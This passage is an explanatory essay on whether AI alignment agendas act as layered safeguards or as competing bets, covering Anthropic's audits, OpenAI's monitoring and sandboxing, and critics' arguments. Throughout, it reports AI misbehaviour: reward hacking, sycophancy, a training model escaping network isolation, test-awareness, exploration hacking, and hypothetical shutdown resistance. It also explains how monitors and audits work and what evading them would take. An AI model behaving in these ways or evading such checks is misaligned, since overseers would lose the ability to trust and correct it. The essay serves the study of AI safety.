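# Alignment research agendas as complementary safety layers or as rival bets

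## What does it mean to run alignment agendas as layers or as rival bets?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers pursue it through several lines of work, called alignment agendas. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Scalable oversight helps people judge work that is too hard for them to check directly. In formal methods, researchers try to prove that a system meets a written specification.

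A developer that funds all three agendas may want to use the results together as layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses. Or it may regard the agendas as rival bets on the same job, and plan to compare them and keep the best. The two plans can look identical in the first year, since both begin by funding everything. They lead to different decisions when money runs short or an agenda produces disappointing results.

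### Why systems do not simply do as intended

Developers of modern AI systems design a training process instead of writing the system's behaviour line by line. Through training, a neural network (a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values) acquires its abilities. Developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Training strengthens whatever earns a good score, which is only a stand-in for what people want.

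*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes chatbots that learn to pander to each user's opinions because their training rewards answers users approve of. It also cites a model that found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Researchers call this reward hacking. Because scientists cannot yet say what goals, if any, today's systems have, much of the field defines alignment modestly as ensuring that AI behaves as intended.

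### What each agenda would deliver

Interpretability covers methods that examine a model's internal computations to learn what it represents or intends. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch that Sharkey and colleagues review, researchers often break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Finding the right parts is difficult because a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several kinds of thing. Other researchers start with a concept, such as honesty, and look for where the network represents it. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood only if the knowledge lets someone predict its behaviour or achieve another practical aim with it. For example, interpretability could produce an alarm for a customer-service model. If the model wrote that a refund had gone out, the alarm would fire when the internal activity matched a pattern that researchers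 had tied to deception, even if the text looked ordinary.

Scalable oversight relies on human judgement. Its best-known form is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. This depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes other methods. In one, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces, weaker AIs solve them, and further training teaches the AIs the combined skill. In another, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgements in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor, which it did in experiments on some tasks but not others. If a hospital bought a 40,000-line drug-dosing program that none of its staff could check, a working debate method could still let a staff member find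 a fatal error, because one AI would point to the line and the other would fail to explain it away.

Formal methods are ways to prove mathematically that a system, or part of it, meets a written specification. An engineer might prove that an insulin pump's controller never commands more than a set dose. Such a proof covers every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Casper and Mindermann see a role for formal methods both in building systems that are guaranteed to meet their specification and in verifying systems after they are built.

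Such proofs are hard to produce for neural networks, which are highly non-linear statistical models of messy processes such as human behaviour. Dung and Mai observe that most attempts at guaranteed safety either avoid neural networks or depart considerably from the standard way of training them. Any proof also covers only what its specification states, so the proof about the pump does not establish whether the set dose is right for the patient.

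### Agenda, technique, safeguard

An agenda is a line of research. A technique is a procedure that the research yields and that engineers can apply to a given model. A safeguard in operation is a technique applied to a system in use, together with a person or an automatic rule that acts on the result. People often call interpretability "a layer", but strictly it is an agenda, and research does not stop anything from going wrong in a running system.

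Reinforcement learning from human feedback has gone from research agenda to technique to safeguard. In the original idea, human raters judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that would rate highly. Engineers turned that into a procedure of moderate cost which they could add to other training, and Dung and Mai now count it as a default ingredient of many language-model pipelines. Some work on debate is still at the first stage. Mathematical results show that, under idealised assumptions, debate favours the truth even when the opponent is much stronger. Debate becomes a technique when somebody can run it on an actual model with actual judges, and a safeguard when a lost debate changes what the model does or whether the developer releases it.

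An agenda becomes a layer only when it has produced something usable. If a project funds five agendas and they have produced two working techniques, it has at most two layers from them.

Alignment methods can be rivals at one level and layers at another. Within interpretability, Dung and Mai describe representation engineering, which finds the direction in a network's activity that goes with a concept and then adds or subtracts it. They also describe sparse autoencoders, which decompose the activity into many finer-grained concepts. Representation engineering gives practical control with little retraining, while sparse autoencoders aim at greater causal precision but still face serious problems of scale. A project could test these two against each other, keep the better one, and layer it with a debate method and a proof about some component. This arrangement is missed if we ask only whether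 whole agendas are complements or rivals.

### Defence in depth

A layer is a safeguard that developers use together with others, so that harm occurs only if several fail at once. Defence in depth means relying on several layers because nobody trusts any one of them alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from medicine, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through but together cut the risk substantially. Its AI example is a model with safety training, combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Developers have adopted this language too, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) OpenAI sorts its protections into four layers.

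The usual picture of layered defence comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through.

Reason wrote that some holes in the slices come from the mistakes and rule-breaking of people on the spot, while others come from decisions that designers and managers made much earlier, whose effects can stay hidden for years. At Chernobyl, operators broke the plant's procedures and switched off one safety system after another, so a single group of people opened holes in several slices. The model therefore doesn't justify treating the slices as independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several layers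 at once, and a stack of alignment techniques could fail this way just as a reactor can.

### Parallel development and downselection

The idea of rival bets comes from research and development management. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) considers projects in which several approaches to an objective look possible, the outcome of each is uncertain, and an early choice may be wrong. The manager can continue two or more approaches until a clear choice emerges. According to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), Abernathy and Rosenbloom define a parallel strategy as pursuing at least two different approaches to "a single task" at the same time, when success with any one of them is enough. They contrast it with a sequential strategy, in which the manager backs the approach that looks best and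 turns to another only if it fails.

A rival bet is an agenda that a project funds as one of several candidates for the same job, intending to keep the best. Downselection is the planned decision to drop some candidates and concentrate resources on the rest. The economist Richard Nelson argued for this approach in 1959, in work that grew out of the RAND Corporation's studies of weapons development for the US Air Force. He reasoned that early estimates of cost and performance were notoriously unreliable and preliminary studies were fairly cheap, so it could be worth starting several designs and shortening the list as the estimates improved. He thought this suited cases where scientific knowledge is too thin for a confident choice and time is too short to try the options one after another. Alignment research looks much like such a case when AI capabilities are advancing quickly. RAND's researchers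 also concluded that the value of extra candidates falls quickly beyond three or four.

The definition requires the approaches to address "a single task". Debate mainly produces a training signal, interpretability mainly inspects what training has produced, and a proof certifies some property of a component. The three agendas therefore become rivals only if the project defines the task broadly, as something like "give us enough confidence in this system to use it". A manager who has not defined the task cannot sensibly compare them as rivals.

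### How the two framings differ

Both framings rely on redundancy, which is one reason people shift between them. In parallel development, researchers pursue several candidates because they don't know in advance which will succeed, and once one does, they no longer need the others. Defence in depth needs redundancy for as long as the system runs, because any one layer might be enough on a given occasion, but nobody relies on the same layer being enough the next time.

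The framings also require different things of a developer that has to justify using a system. The developer may do this through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are already common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

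| | Agendas as layers | Agendas as rival bets |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does this agenda catch that the others miss? | Which agenda does the job best? |
| Success | The combination is safe enough | One agenda can carry the job |
| Money stops | When the agenda has no protection to add to the rest | At a planned downselection, when another candidate is clearly ahead |
| Evidence wanted | Results on the cases where the other layers fail | Results on the whole job, side by side with the rivals |

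Invented numbers show how far apart the bottom row can pull the verdicts. Suppose testers plant 100 faults in a model's work. A debate method finds 90 of them. An interpretability probe finds only 30, but those include 8 of the 10 that debate missed. A third method finds 88, all of them among debate's 90. A manager running a contest drops the probe at once and keeps the third method in play as a close second. A manager building layers does the reverse: the probe lifts the total from 90 to 98, and the third method adds nothing. Both have read the same test results correctly. (Real faults do not come with a known total, and planted ones may be easier to find, so an actual project would be much less sure of any of these figures.)

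Some arrangements are neither layers nor rival bets. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve. If resistance to being shut down became a serious problem in AI systems, for example, it would help to have another training method ready that makes such resistance less likely. A reserve method is not a layer, because it provides no protection today, but it has not been eliminated as a losing bet would be. Lenfle found another option in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb and the textbook example of parallel development. Scientists had identified seven methods of separating the needed form of uranium by 1941, and the project eventually combined three of them rather than simply picking a winner. Lenfle concludes that managers can combine approaches or add new ones along the way. The project combined methods for production, however,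 so it offers little evidence about whether combined safeguards protect.

### Why a single project sharpens the choice

Suppose a single project, perhaps run by one or more governments, did all the work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its choice between layers and bets would matter more than any company's does today.

At present, an agenda can survive one developer dropping it. Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review while working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Goodfire and several universities, including Harvard and Melbourne. If one of these employers lost interest in mechanistic interpretability, the others could carry on, the staff could move, and the employer could read the results and change its mind. The world would still be running several bets even if each company ran only one. A unified project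 would have no outside competitor to continue the work it dropped. University researchers might continue, but probably without access to the most capable models, which matter most. After a few years, the researchers would have dispersed and their tools would no longer fit current systems, so the project would be slow to return to the agenda just when its chosen approach had failed and time was shortest.

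The RAND economists raised a related worry about the Air Force in the 1950s. In Lenfle's account, they thought its research and development was too centralised, and argued that diversity should be the guiding principle and that avoiding duplication was not necessarily a virtue. Their case supports the concern only by analogy, because it dealt with weapons and with a buyer who could still spread work among several contractors.

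A unified project can also try every agenda on the same model with the same tests, and require teams to make their techniques work together. Companies that guard their models from each other find this hard to do. A unified project could therefore run the agendas better than a divided industry could, whether as layers or as rival bets. But it would have to choose deliberately which agendas to keep, because no one outside would happen to correct its decision.

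## Who treats the agendas as layers, and who thinks one approach must carry the weight?

The companies that build the most capable models mostly plan to use layers of safeguards. Some of their critics think layers will fail against a system smarter than the people who built those layers, and a few of these critics think a single method, mathematical proof, could succeed where layers fail. The two camps often disagree about how capable a system the safeguards will have to contain, and a safeguard that works on an AI about as able as a human expert may be useless on a far more capable one.

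### Anthropic's case for bumpers

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes an approach to early AGI modeled on bowling bumpers, which keep a beginner's ball out of the gutter so that it still hits a few pins. Developers may not know how to train a reliably aligned model, but they may be able to notice when training has gone wrong and try again.

The developer starts with a model trained to predict text and uses current methods, including current forms of scalable oversight, to train it into a helpful and honest assistant. At several points during training, auditors examine the model with many methods in parallel, including looking at its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, researchers look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change something and try again. Once the audits find no more warning signs, the company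 releases the model gradually and monitors it, which adds a further set of bumpers. In a small example Anthropic gives from its own work, tests on partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model found reward hacking on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed it.

The plan depends on the hypothesis that a fairly small number of rounds will produce a model that sets off no more alarms, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Most of the risk lies in the second part. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might stop setting off alarms because repeated rounds have selected one whose misalignment the alarms miss, rather than because it has improved.

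Four premises support the hypothesis and the priority that Anthropic gives it:

- **Detection is feasible.** If an early AGI is misaligned enough to do irreversible damage, some known technique could reveal this in time.
- **Alignment is not clearly trivial.** Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned system, so developers need the bumpers.
- **Alignment is probably achievable.** Roughly today's training methods can produce an adequately aligned early AGI, at least under ideal conditions.
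- **Theory will not arrive in time.** Researchers are unlikely to learn soon how to predict whether a given attempt at alignment will succeed.

Anthropic argues that developers will reach most plausible levels of confidence more easily by building and testing bumpers than by working out a deeper science of alignment. This makes the Bumpers programme as a whole a bet that competes with theoretical research for priority, although its individual audits serve as layers to one another.

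Anthropic doesn't think any single method is reliable enough (Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind takes a similar view of interpretability), but it does think half a dozen together would be, if each were built to a production standard. By Anthropic's account, to get past all of them, a model would have to do harm deliberately without revealing its intention in its written reasoning or in the internal features that researchers can read, even while testers manipulated its inputs and internal states. It would also have to tell real opportunities to do harm from the many fake ones that testers had planted. It would have to do all this with little hidden reasoning, while people not much less capable than it spot-checked its work.

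The 2025 evidence for the premise about detection was encouraging. In its first major trial of alignment audits, Anthropic found that several independent methods could reveal facts about a model that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show. It had also seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic would not have known about a model that evaded every test.

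Later experience has been mixed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave a limited group of its staff access to a model built for long tasks, and saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new evaluations. A defender of layers could fairly say that a later safeguard caught what an earlier one had missed. But Anthropic's plan depends mainly on audits before release, and in this case the pre-release evaluations failed.

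Anthropic's case for bumpers covers only early AGI, meaning systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. With systems that reason much better than people, current training methods may stop working, and developers could repeat the loop of training and auditing without ever reaching a clean audit. Systems much better than people at thinking about AI safety might also find ways past the bumpers that no human tester would imagine, so a clean audit would be weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic hopes that by then developers will have well-aligned AI researchers to help with the harder problem. A great deal therefore depends on aligning the early systems, because a misaligned AI researcher could sabotage the work of making its successors safe.

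### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI developed its current scheme after a security incident in July 2026 convinced it that sandboxing alone would not contain highly capable models. Sandboxing means running a model in a closed computing environment that limits what it can reach. In August the company described three safeguards that reinforce one another, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring detects worrying behaviour, alignment makes harmful actions less likely, and security measures limit what a system can affect. By November OpenAI had four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring.

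OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. While training a model, it is least sure of the model's alignment, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring, and it gives its most capable models no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models test the sandbox by trying to reach the internet or contact agents that should be off limits. When employees start using a model for practical work, they give it access to code repositories, internal messages and more of the internet, and the company then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

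This shift is hard to avoid, because a model with no access to anything is not much use. An employee who wants help with a company's real code must give the model access to it, which means loosening some of the containment. As a result, OpenAI depends more on alignment just as the model becomes able to do more damage, even though it admits that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore requires a safety review of the protections, both individually and combined, before a model moves to the next stage. It also wants structured safety documentation before training continues, although its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

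The monitoring layer is an example of how a research agenda can enter daily use. OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text the model produces at each step. The classifiers pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning they can see. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring uses an estimated 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

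In September, a model in training got around its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. To intervene faster in future, it built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家.

OpenAI's practice is good evidence that a developer can run several safeguards together, but it doesn't show whether the three agendas would cover one another's gaps. Most of the four layers are security engineering. Interpretability contributes through the classifiers, but the company does not publicly describe a comparable role for debate or mathematical proof.

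Both companies also assume that they can learn from one system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI said so in an earlier account of its philosophy, quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, which described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Anthropic likewise expects the difference between today's models and early AGI to be more of degree than of kind. If that is right, developers will make their mistakes while the harm is still tolerable.

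### Why an adversary changes the argument

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in the slices line up by chance, but a capable system working against its developers would look for the place where they line up. A night watchman who checks nine of a building's ten doors will stop about 90% of people who try a door at random, but he will almost never stop a burglar who has watched him for a week and knows which door he skips.

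Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the best-known form of this objection in 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that engineers usually learn from failure, but the first failure to align a sufficiently powerful system could kill everyone, so alignment methods have to work on the first critical attempt. Developers will have tested those methods only on weaker systems that could not have killed them, in conditions unlike those in which the methods must work. The same year, his colleague Nate Soares reviewed several research plans and argued that they mostly did not address the hardest parts of the problem.

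Other critics expect common-cause failure. If most alignment ideas fail in the same hard cases, combining five of them may protect people little better than using one.

Defenders of combined methods reply that a stack can include any method, so if one method would be enough alone, a stack that includes it would be enough too. This is sound as long as the methods don't interfere with one another, and it means that a critic who rejects every possible stack must also reject every single method. The argument doesn't help a developer whose methods are all weak, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

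Weak layers can even do harm. Suppose a developer has five methods that would each fail against a determined system, and that together they cut the risk of disaster by a tenth. Having five safeguards makes a release look responsible, and if the developer therefore releases a model it would otherwise have kept back, the layers have made the world less safe. OpenAI can reply that it adopted defence in depth and still held models back, including GPT-6.1 Astra. That is evidence that layers do not always make a developer complacent. But the company's pauses came in a year when things had visibly gone wrong, and the critics worry most about a system that gives no visible sign of trouble.

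Another reply is that an adversarial AI may not know which defences surround it, and it can't test them freely without risking an alarm. Developers can also limit its computing power and its opportunities to act. These constraints give developers an advantage, but it shrinks if models can read published accounts of how developers monitor them. It is safer to assume that a model knows the defences, and Anthropic recommends tests on that basis. Researchers who know every bumper would deliberately build a misaligned model to get past them all. If they succeed, the bumpers need work, but Anthropic counts a failure as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in so many other ways.

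People who favour layers also point to ordinary engineering. Nobody builds a bridge that could survive anything, and companies defend their computers with overlapping measures that they know to be imperfect. Computer security is the better comparison because, unlike bridge building, it involves intelligent attackers. Layered defences do a great deal of good there, but a company that loses its customer records can usually recover and repair the fault. Whether layers are good enough for AI depends on whether people could recover from the first serious breach, which Yudkowsky denies.

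Yudkowsky thinks none of the existing agendas is close to adequate. MIRI now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, instead of urging developers to pick one agenda and fund it.

### The claim that proof is the only path

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro accept the argument about adversaries but think mathematical proof offers a solution. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they call current alignment work valuable but inadequate, because malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit the weaknesses in any system that nobody has proved safe. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and a proof that is extremely hard to find may still be easy to check. People could therefore demand a proof from an AI they do not trust, run it through a simple and reliable checker,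 and accept the result whatever the AI's motives were.

Suppose a neural network has learned to steer an aircraft. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, AI-powered interpretability tools would extract the algorithm the network had learned and turn it into ordinary code. People, with help from AI, would write the code's requirements. An AI would then produce the finished code and a proof that it meets those requirements, and the aircraft's hardware would run only code that came with such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a plane that won't fly into buildings. They want the same protection for laboratories, drones and the factories that make AI chips, so that even a hostile AI would find little it could use.

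Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proof for safety, but their plan can still use interpretability. They describe two ways to obtain code that is simple enough to verify: an AI writes it directly, or interpretability tools recover it from a trained network. They do not expect the deployed systems to be neural networks. Cancelling interpretability research because of the phrase "only path" in their title would close one of the two routes.

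Their claim is also narrower than the title suggests. They argue that proof is the only path that *guarantees* safe and controlled AGI, and they distinguish between a world that turns out to be safe and one in which people can be extremely confident of safety. Anthropic could accept this without changing its strategy, since it admits that the Bumpers approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. The two sides disagree about whether going ahead without a guarantee is too risky, and whether people could get one in time.

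Some objections to provable safety are older than the 2023 paper. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a real AGI would keep to its original goal. He suspected that any design simple enough for such a proof would need an impossible amount of computing power. He added that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories.

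Proofs are hard to find, and Tegmark and Omohundro's partial answer is to let AI find them. They report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a large formal library in 2020, and that a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. But their example of a complete operating system that people have proved correct is seL4, which is a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). They say that it took "gargantuan effort", and an AGI would be vastly larger.

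Even with better theorem provers, people would still have to decide what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to express mathematically, and they suggest starting with easier requirements, such as proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Such a proof would be valuable, but it would not stop an intruder with a stolen password.

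The plan also needs political agreement. Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to block code that lacks a proof. A unified AGI project could impose this rule on its own machines, but it could not be sure that machines elsewhere followed it. For now, the proposal is much more convincing as a way to secure particular components than as a complete answer for AGI.

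### Adversaria and Basinland

In an October 2025 talk, which colleagues wrote up in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, offered a way to understand the dispute. He argued that nobody knows how hard alignment is, or even what kind of problem it is, and described two extreme possibilities.

In the world he calls Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant. Safeguards have to withstand the worst case, a single weakness can be fatal, and partial solutions are dangerous because they make people feel safe. Developers would need more time, a much deeper science of intelligence and tight restrictions on deployment.

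Alignment is also hard in Basinland, but nothing there works against the developers. A basin is like a valley, in which a ball rolls to the same low point from wherever it starts. If developers can get a model near a good basin, automated methods and other AIs can move it the rest of the way. Small errors don't matter much, and several partial solutions can add up to one that works, so it makes sense to combine methods and rely on defence in depth. Irving calls Basinland non-adversarial but not safe, and he still wants monitoring and plans for incidents there.

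Irving borrowed the device from cryptography. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds, any of which might be ours, depending on how hard certain mathematical problems are. In some, cryptography is impossible, while in another even strangers can set up a shared secret over a public channel. Impagliazzo wanted to show what depended on the unanswered questions, not to guess which world is ours.

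The same exercise makes the positions on alignment easier to compare. The arguments of Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Omohundro would be right in Adversaria. Anthropic says Bumpers mainly suits cases of intermediate difficulty, where alignment is achievable but not trivial, which sounds much more like Basinland. Each side's advice is reasonable in its own world, but Anthropic's clean audits would be falsely reassuring in Adversaria, and a developer in Basinland that waited for a proof could waste years in which useful and fairly safe systems might have helped with the research.

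The security incidents of 2026 do not settle which world we are in, because any incident that is detected can be read either way. When a model finds its way around network isolation, it exploits a gap between what its developers intended and what they enforced, as we would expect in Irving's Adversaria. But OpenAI noticed, stopped the work and built a way to stop it faster next time, which is how people would want layers to work.

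Irving suggests looking for questions whose answers would help show which world we are in. Researchers could study which kinds of training produce alignment that survives pressure and which produce a fragile imitation, what gaps in a specification lead to when a system optimises hard in real use, or whether any oversight method keeps working beyond human ability. He also argues that techniques useful in either world are safer bets than those that assume one of them. Interpretability is one of his examples, since it could help developers defend against the worst case and recognise a good basin.

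### The answer may change with capability

Which of the two worlds applies could change over time. An AI system that makes clumsy mistakes under close human supervision may belong in Basinland, while one that understands its overseers better than they understand it may belong in Adversaria. Anthropic's limit on the Bumpers strategy implies something similar.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also said that alignment may not be enough for the most capable systems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they have proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The limits would be adjustable as people gained confidence in the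 safety techniques and as human abilities developed. OpenAI wants the test for crossing the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as ability grows.

The leading defenders of layers do not claim that their present methods will work at every level of capability, and their critics are mostly concerned with the highest levels. A developer could agree with both by using layers up to some capability ceiling and refusing to go beyond it without much stronger evidence. But the developer would have to estimate that ceiling, which Anthropic concedes is not trivial, although it expects capability tests, red-teaming and warning signs from earlier models to help.

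Those tests have their own weakness, because more capable models can recognise an artificial test and adjust their behaviour to what they think the developers expect. OpenAI acknowledged this in research described in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. Its remedy is again to combine methods, and it finds that fixed tests, observation of real use and deliberate attacks by AI auditors give more convincing evidence together than any one alone. That is a sensible way to measure today's models, but someone who believes in Adversaria would reply that a system able to fool one test might fool them all, and that the ceiling is most dangerous if developers pass it without noticing.

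### No funder has announced a contest

No alignment funder seems to have published a plan for choosing between agendas ("downselection"), with a date and a test for the decision. If the agendas were rival bets in the full sense, somebody would be planning that choice. For now, downselection remains a framing that writers on AI borrow from research management.

Irving described the Alignment Project, the programme behind the conference where he spoke, as funding many different bets across different fields. He said that nobody knows which will succeed and that there is a real chance none will. But he expects to need several new ideas that fit together, and the project tries to show researchers where their work connects with other people's. If three of its bets succeeded, the project would presumably want to use all three.

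Those who would rely on one approach don't call for a contest either. Tegmark and Omohundro chose proof because of what a proof is, without waiting for it to beat debate or interpretability in a trial. Their reasoning gives them little cause to trust such a trial, because it would have to use systems that are safe enough to experiment with, and a method that won there could still fail against a much more capable adversary. Downselection is easier to defend in Basinland, where developers can learn more about future systems by testing today's. But partial solutions also work well together there, so a project would have less reason to keep only one.

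## Which agendas can be applied to the same model, and which exclude one another?

A project cannot decide purely by preference whether to treat alignment agendas as layers or rival bets. Some pairs of techniques need to control the same stage of training, so engineers cannot apply both to one model, however much money they have. Other pairs barely interact. Following a single model from training to use helps distinguish these cases by showing where each agenda acts on it.

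### One model from training to use

Suppose a developer is building an AI research assistant. The developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, the network then learns from examples of good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the network produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Dung and Mai note that in this standard pipeline the model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, while the later stages mainly draw them out.

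Scalable oversight supplies the score during reinforcement learning. Interpretability applies to the trained network, first in audits before release and later while the model runs. Formal methods apply mostly to ordinary software outside the network, such as the sandbox or the program that controls whether the assistant may delete a file.

### How debate produces a training signal

Debate can serve as a way of fine-tuning a model that has already been through pretraining, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, propose. They have in mind a model that does AI research inside the company that built it. Suppose the question is whether a change to the company's training code will leave its experimental results the same. A round might go like this:

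1. One copy of the model answers yes and gives its reasons.
2. A second copy disputes one of them, say the claim that the new code reads the data in the same order.
3. The debaters break that claim into smaller claims, pick one to dispute, and continue down a single branch of the argument.
4. A human judge looks only at the last small claim, perhaps whether one line sorts a list before or after another line shuffles it, and decides which debater is right.
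5. The winner receives a reward, and training adjusts the network towards what the winner did.

Debate training uses a pretrained model, a set of questions and many small human judgements to produce rewards, which then change the model. Its designers want honesty to be the best strategy for both debaters at equilibrium (when neither could earn more reward by changing its strategy).

In theory, debate between two players with unlimited computing power and perfect play could let a judge who can do only quick checks settle any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions would be exponentially long to write out. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can present an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither side could find in a realistic amount of time. Under the classic rules, a debater loses if it cannot identify the flaw,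 so an obfuscated argument lets the dishonest side force a draw.

Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid this with a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate. One copy, the prover, divides its case into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The estimator can express doubt without finding the flaw, and the designers try to set the rewards so that an obfuscated argument loses. The protocol works only if small changes in the probabilities have little effect on the result. Otherwise it returns no answer, which is safe but of little use if it happens on most important questions.

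The experiments are less encouraging than the theory. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but so far it has not helped when this information gap was smaller or absent. This limitation is serious because a person overseeing a superhuman researcher could have every relevant file and still be unable to follow the work.

### How an interpretability audit works

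An audit can begin once a network has been trained. Suppose the developer wants to know whether its research assistant ever reports results that the assistant's internal activity represents as false. The developer could use representation engineering, which finds a direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a concept.

The auditors write several hundred pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt leads the model to answer a question honestly and the other leads it to lie about the same fact. They run each prompt through the model and record its activity at one point in the computation as a list of several thousand numbers. In the simplest version, they average the lists from the honest runs and subtract the average of the lists from the dishonest runs, which gives a direction, *v*. They then score a new answer by computing *v · h*, where *h* is the activity recorded for that answer.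 A low score means that the activity resembles the dishonest runs.

The auditors check the score on pairs they held back. They also add the direction *v* to the network's activity, or subtract it, to see whether the answers become more or less honest. They need this second check because the prompts that produced lies might also have been longer or ruder, and the score could be separating the two groups by that difference instead. If the direction passes both checks, the auditors score the assistant's real reports and read the most suspicious ones themselves.

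The audit uses the network's activity and a set of examples that people have labelled. It produces evidence, for instance that 14 reports resemble the runs in which the model lied. The audit does not itself improve the model, so someone still has to change the training, hold back the release, or use the direction found in the network's activity to steer the model while it runs.

### What debate and inspection supply to each other

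Debate rewards a model for what it writes, so the rewards will not reveal a shortcut that wins debates in training but goes wrong elsewhere. They can also hide exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never strengthens that strategy. For example, a debater might never produce a certain good counterargument. Its rewards would then level off, just as they would if it were already debating as well as it could.

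Buhl and colleagues therefore want evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards, which they call an exploration guarantee. They admit that nobody yet knows how to get one, and they strongly expect it to require new methods of looking inside the model. One idea is to use interpretability to predict whether training levelled off because play was good or because the model had failed to explore. Another is to search the structure of the weights, the network's adjustable values, for signs that some missing training data would have had an outsized effect on reward. Some of their suggestions don't require looking inside the model. For example, engineers could freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward did not fall much, that would be evidence that the prover had not been holding back.

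Inspection has the opposite weakness, because it can find a pattern in the network without showing whether the pattern is good or bad. Suppose auditors find a pattern that is active whenever the assistant withholds information. The same pattern could be active when the assistant refuses to give a stranger somebody's home address and when it leaves a failed experiment out of a report, so a person has to decide which case is a problem.

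Human judgement is also needed earlier, because *v* points towards honesty only if people knew which answers in the prompt pairs were true. Labelling answers is easy for questions about capital cities and hard for a 200-page analysis that no employee can check. In the hard cases, the labels would have to come from some form of scalable oversight, possibly debate. Debate could therefore improve the labels used for inspection, and researchers could use inspection to check whether training by debate had worked.

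This is a good reason to fund both agendas, although they would not be fully independent checks. If debate labelled a hundred false analyses as true, auditors who used those labels to find their direction would repeat those errors in the audit.

### The parts of a guaranteed-safe design

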